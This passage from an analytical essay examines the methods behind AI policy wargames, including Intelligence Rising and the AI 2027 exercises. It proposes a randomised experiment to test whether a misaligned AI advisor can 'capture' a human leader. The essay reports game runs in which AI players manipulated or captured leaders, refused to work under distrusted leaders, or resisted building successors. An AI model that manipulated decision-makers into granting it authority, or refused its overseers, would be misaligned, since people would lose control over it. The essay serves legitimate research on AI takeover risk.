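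Rubel also thinks that when umpires decide the outcome by judgement, a game can reveal flaws in a plan but cannot show "who would win". In the 2000 Global War Game, a small group of experts played the national leadership and approved moves quickly and aggressively under pressure from the game's directors. The commanders under them struck first and won a great victory. The official report concluded that fast, networked command was very valuable, but Rubel, who had watched the game, thought the leaders' behaviour was too unrealistic to support that conclusion. An AI advisor would likewise look influential if the player acting as president approved its proposals quickly to keep the game moving.

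Part of a game can still produce something like experimental data. Rubel points out that when players in a simulated war send each other orders and reports, they really are communicating, even though the ships are imaginary. Similarly, if the AI player talks the president's player out of a decision about imaginary data centres, one person really has persuaded another. Whether the AI then takes over the world depends on the facilitator's rulings, so organisers who want to count something should count changed decisions rather than endings.

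Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend games for studying rare events and other topics where evidence is hard to observe. Their case depends on ecological validity, which is how closely people's behaviour in a test matches their behaviour in the real world. They think games do better on this than surveys because players interact, face the consequences of their choices and often have relevant experience. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, replies that a game can be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough, especially when the real decision could destroy cities.

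Lin-Greenberg and colleagues suggest using games to explain outcomes, not to predict them. Tecott thinks games can also help with prediction, since understanding the causes of a decision should make it easier to predict. She thinks running a well-designed experimental game many times should let researchers revise their estimate of how one factor affects another. This is compatible with Rubel's warning, which is about pooling games that nobody designed to be analysed together.

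### The weaknesses of the 43 games, and what would fix them

Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not design their 43 games as an experiment. Their study is useful here because it documents its own weaknesses better than other accounts of AI games do.

#### The same people designed, ran and reported the game

The facilitators admit that they push the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. For example, they deliberately made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, so that players would conclude that it might be faster than they expected. The facilitators later found the faster pace surprisingly accurate. Even so, when companies in the game outpace governments, the result is partly due to the speed the facilitators chose.

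Money probably had little to do with this, because the facilitators received a fixed fee for some games and nothing for about half. But one stated purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and a run in which little goes wrong would do that poorly.

The remedy is to have one group design the game, another run it from a written script and a third analyse the records. Lawfare warns that designers who also adjudicate could, in the worst case, steer a game towards a result that justifies a sponsor's programme. Rubel wants analysts who have no stake in the result and cannot be fired for reporting an unwelcome one. He has doubts about contractors because they generally hope for another contract.

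Unwelcome results are easy to miss. In a wargame before the Battle of Midway, Japanese umpires revived a carrier that American bombers had sunk. Historians often cite this as a sign of overconfidence, but Rubel defends the ruling because the sinking came from a very unlikely roll of the dice. He argues that the planners' worse mistake was failing even to add search flights after somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet. For an organisation that worries about AI, the unwelcome result might be a president who listens politely to a manipulative advisor and then ignores its advice. The organisers might dismiss that run as dull or blame the AI player.

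#### The games were not independent

The three facilitators regularly shared what they had learned with one another. This is good practice for teaching, but it means the 43 games provide less information than 43 independent experiments would. If each facilitator ran about 14 games, and the results of games under the same facilitator had a correlation of only 0.1, the series would provide about as much information as 18 independent games (43 ÷ (1 + 13.3 × 0.1)). The true correlation is unknown.

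New facilitators would help, but the project recruited its new ones through the existing facilitators' professional networks, so they may share the same assumptions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run their own games and compare lessons. Similar results from a team that doubts AI is dangerous would be stronger evidence than another 43 games run by the same three people.

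#### Most games left no form

The facilitators completed a form for only 17 of the 43 games, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games.

Missing records limit how precisely anyone can count events across the games. If 12 of the 17 forms mentioned a company hiding research from its government, the true number could be anywhere from 12 to 38 of the 43 games, or 28 to 88 per cent. A larger sample would not fix this if facilitators still filled in forms only when they had time or the game had been memorable. It would be better to have an observer complete the form before anyone leaves the room. The form would also need a question about advice, because the study's list of themes, as described, does not mention it.

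#### The players already knew about AI

In 25 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and most of the games with a known location took place in Britain. The facilitators think this expertise made the players' actions more realistic, and it may have. But it also makes the games weak evidence of how a cabinet of people who have spent their careers on taxes and foreign policy would act.

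Organisers could run the same game with retired diplomats or local politicians and compare them with the usual players. If both groups trust the AI about equally, the players' background matters less than critics might fear.

The study also excludes potentially informative games. These include earlier versions, which Avin and colleagues had tested at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants, and games with the policy tree that the designers added in 2023. Excluding them was reasonable because the rules had changed, but comparing games with and without the tree might show whether government teams struggled to find good regulations because the problem was hard or because the earlier game gave them too little to work with.

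### The circle around *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's games bear more directly on the question of capture because someone plays the AI, but they provide even less countable data. Groups apply through a form, so they are likely to be interested in the project's ideas already. Some players then choose to write about what happened, within the limits of confidentiality. The project has described how games tend to end, but no tally of outcomes appears to have been published as of October 2026.

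A handful of accounts can't show how often an outcome occurred across all the runs. If players had described six of the project's first 35 or so runs, and the AI had captured a leader in four of those six, the total could be anywhere from 4 to 33 of the 35. The project could narrow that range without naming anyone by publishing one line per run with the AI's goals, the main decisions and the ending.

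The games also influence one another through *AI 2027*. Early exercises informed the scenario, and later ones start from it, often with players who have read it. If an AI player in an early game gained power by lobbying officials, *AI 2027* may have presented lobbying as more plausible as a result. An AI player in a later game who has read the scenario may then try lobbying too. The second result would be partly a copy of the first, so the two would not be independent evidence.

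For this reason, events that depart from the scenario are better evidence. The AI that refused to work under leaders it did not trust, and the misaligned AIs that did not want to build their own successors, were not part of the plot of *AI 2027*. A cleaner way to avoid the circularity would be to commission a starting scenario from people who have not read *AI 2027* and recruit players who have not read it either. Such people may now be easier to find in a provincial government than among AI policy staff in Washington.

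### How many games it takes

Even with complete records and independent games, a small series leaves wide uncertainty about how often an outcome occurs. If capture occurs in 8 of 10 independent games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate in games of that kind runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. Ten games with no captures would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 31 per cent.

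Comparisons need more games. The humans won the Plan A game and the AIs won Optimal China, but two coin tosses would also split evenly half the time. Even if a safeguard worked perfectly, so that capture happened in every game without it and in none with it, organisers would need four games with it and four without for an exact test to find a significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level.

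Real safeguards would have a smaller effect. The table shows how many games organisers would need to run for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a safeguard, such as giving the president a second advisor, lowers the rate of capture.

| Capture falls from 80% to | Games in each arm | Games in all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 20 |
| 40% | 23 | 46 |
| 50% | 39 | 78 |
| 60% | 82 | 164 |

To detect a halving, from 80 to 40 per cent, organisers would need at least 46 games, 23 in each of the two groups compared. That is slightly more than the Intelligence Rising study covered in nearly four years. These figures use a standard approximation, and a more cautious formula for small samples raises the requirement from 23 to 28 games per group.

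A series needs more games if they share facilitators or players. If each facilitator ran five games, all in the same arm, and their results had a correlation of 0.1, the series would need about 65 games instead of 46. Organisers can avoid much of this increase by having every facilitator run both arms equally often, so that a facilitator who favours the AI does so in both. Repeat players are harder to balance because they learn. Someone whom an AI fooled in one game will be on guard in the next, so each person should play a leader only once.

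The number of games isn't the main obstacle. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has already run "hundreds of immersive simulations" to prepare policymakers and others for crises. Tecott notes that designers who want players to leave with a healthier sense of danger may make very different choices from those who want to test whether one thing causes another. But an organisation that can run hundreds of sessions could use a common script for 50 of them.

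### A design that could test capture

A crisis game about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems shows that large series are possible. Its designers have run it more than a hundred times, with over 500 players. Groups of four to six people act as a cabinet for about three hours. The designers assign each group at random to one of four conditions, which differ only in whether the group can attack the enemy's command systems and whether its own are vulnerable. Players read this information among other details in a two-page handout, so it doesn't stand out. The facilitator reads from a script and may not add anything. Each group then fills in a standard response plan, and its members complete a survey separately.

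The price is that the game barely reacts. Players respond to two versions of a crisis, and what they do in the first has no effect on the second. This removes the need for adjudication, but it would also remove most of what makes an AI advisor interesting. A game about capture could keep the script and the standard forms while letting the advisor talk freely for a fixed time. A session might go like this:

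1. The organisers draw the group's arm at random. Its advisor is honest or misaligned, or it has none.
2. The facilitator presents the crisis, and the leader player privately writes down a choice on each of five decisions.
3. The advisor talks with the leader and her staff for 20 minutes. A group without an advisor spends the same time on a written briefing with the same basic facts.
4. The leader discusses the decisions with her staff, then writes down her choices again and gives her reasons.
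5. In the next round she can confirm or reverse them.

Before the first run, the organisers mark the option in each decision that would serve the misaligned advisor's goals and write down what counts as capture. One workable definition is that the leader switches to a marked option after the advice, the option gives the AI authority it did not have, and the leader confirms that choice in the next round. The same definition has to apply in all three arms, because some leaders will switch to a marked option without any help from an AI.

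The extra arms can greatly change how a result is interpreted. For example, leaders might choose a marked option 60 per cent of the time with a misaligned advisor, 35 per cent with an honest one and 30 per cent with none. The advisor's hidden goals would then account for 25 percentage points, the difference between the misaligned and honest arms. Someone who had run only the misaligned arm would report that the AI got the outcome it wanted in 60 per cent of cases, without knowing how often leaders would have chosen the same option on honest advice.

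Detecting a difference of that size on one decision would take about 62 games in each arm, or 186 in all. Including five decisions in each game reduces the number of games needed. If a leader's choices within one game have a correlation of 0.3, five of them provide about as much information as 2.3 independent choices, and 28 games in each arm would be enough. The reduction is smaller if a leader who catches the advisor in one lie rejects everything it says afterwards.

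Leaders will know they have an advisor, but the organisers can hide its goals if they give both groups with advisors the same warning. At the end, the organisers can ask leaders which kind of advisor they think they had and why. If many guess right because of something the advisor said, they noticed its slant. If they guess right because an organiser seemed nervous, the organisers gave away the answer, which makes the comparison between the groups less reliable.

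Some people are more persuasive than others, so each AI player should play the honest and the misaligned advisor equally often. The AI player has to know the advisor's goals, but it is easier to hide them from adjudicators. Two people who had no part in designing the game can score the transcripts without seeing the advisor's instructions, and the organisers can publish how often the two scorers agreed.

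Another distortion Rubel mentions is that players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, partly because a game ends and they have no "tomorrow" to provide for. A player acting as president who knows it is the last round may hand over the military networks without considering the following year. The organisers can easily reduce this distortion by keeping the number of rounds secret.

Tecott warns that players' behaviour in one scenario may not carry over to another, so a series should use at least two, perhaps a blockade and a financial panic. The organisers should announce the plan before the first run and publish every run, including those they abandoned. An open archive like the Hoover Institution's would let others check the scoring. If officials object to publishing transcripts, the organisers should at least publish players' anonymous choices before and after the advice.

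### Whether playing changes people's views

A game could convince 40 officials that AI advisors are dangerous even if they aren't. The change in the officials' views is a result in its own right, but it isn't evidence about AI.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players' beliefs can change greatly, which the researchers had not expected when they started. Players came to see drastic change from AI as something they could discuss seriously, and many became humbler about planning after other teams wrecked their plans. The facilitators formed these impressions during and just after the games. They say a separate study with surveys and interviews is under way, but no results appear to have come out by October 2026.

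The facilitators' own views changed too. They describe the uncertainty about AI as more "visceral" after so many games. Some of their recommendations to policymakers may therefore reflect how running 15 or 20 games affected them.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that role-play can change people's motivation. *Is the key to sparking climate action a game?* (2018) reports on research led by Juliette Rooney-Varga of the University of Massachusetts Lowell, in which more than 2,000 people from eight countries role-played the United Nations climate talks. Of these participants, 81 per cent became more motivated to combat climate change. Motivation rose even among Americans who favoured free markets, a group more likely to deny that people cause climate change.

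The percentage alone does not show whether a good lecture would have worked as well. Scientists established the causes of climate change independently of any game, so a climate game that motivates people is spreading a well-supported conclusion. Nobody has comparable evidence about how easily an AI could capture a president, so players who become more worried about it after a game could be learning something true or absorbing the designers' assumptions.

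A proper test would survey players before the game, immediately afterwards and about six months later, and compare them with similar people who had only read a briefing. The six-month survey matters because changes in opinion can fade, as most of the AIs' effect did in the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers.

For a game about AI advice, it would be more useful to test what players can do than what they believe. Organisers could later give players and non-players a mix of honest and slanted memos on an unrelated topic and ask which ones they would have someone check. Suppose players flag 70 per cent of the slanted memos and 50 per cent of the honest ones, while non-players flag 40 per cent of the slanted memos and 20 per cent of the honest ones. Playing has then made people more suspicious of everything without making them any better at telling good advice from bad, although the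 results for the slanted memos alone would make the game look successful.
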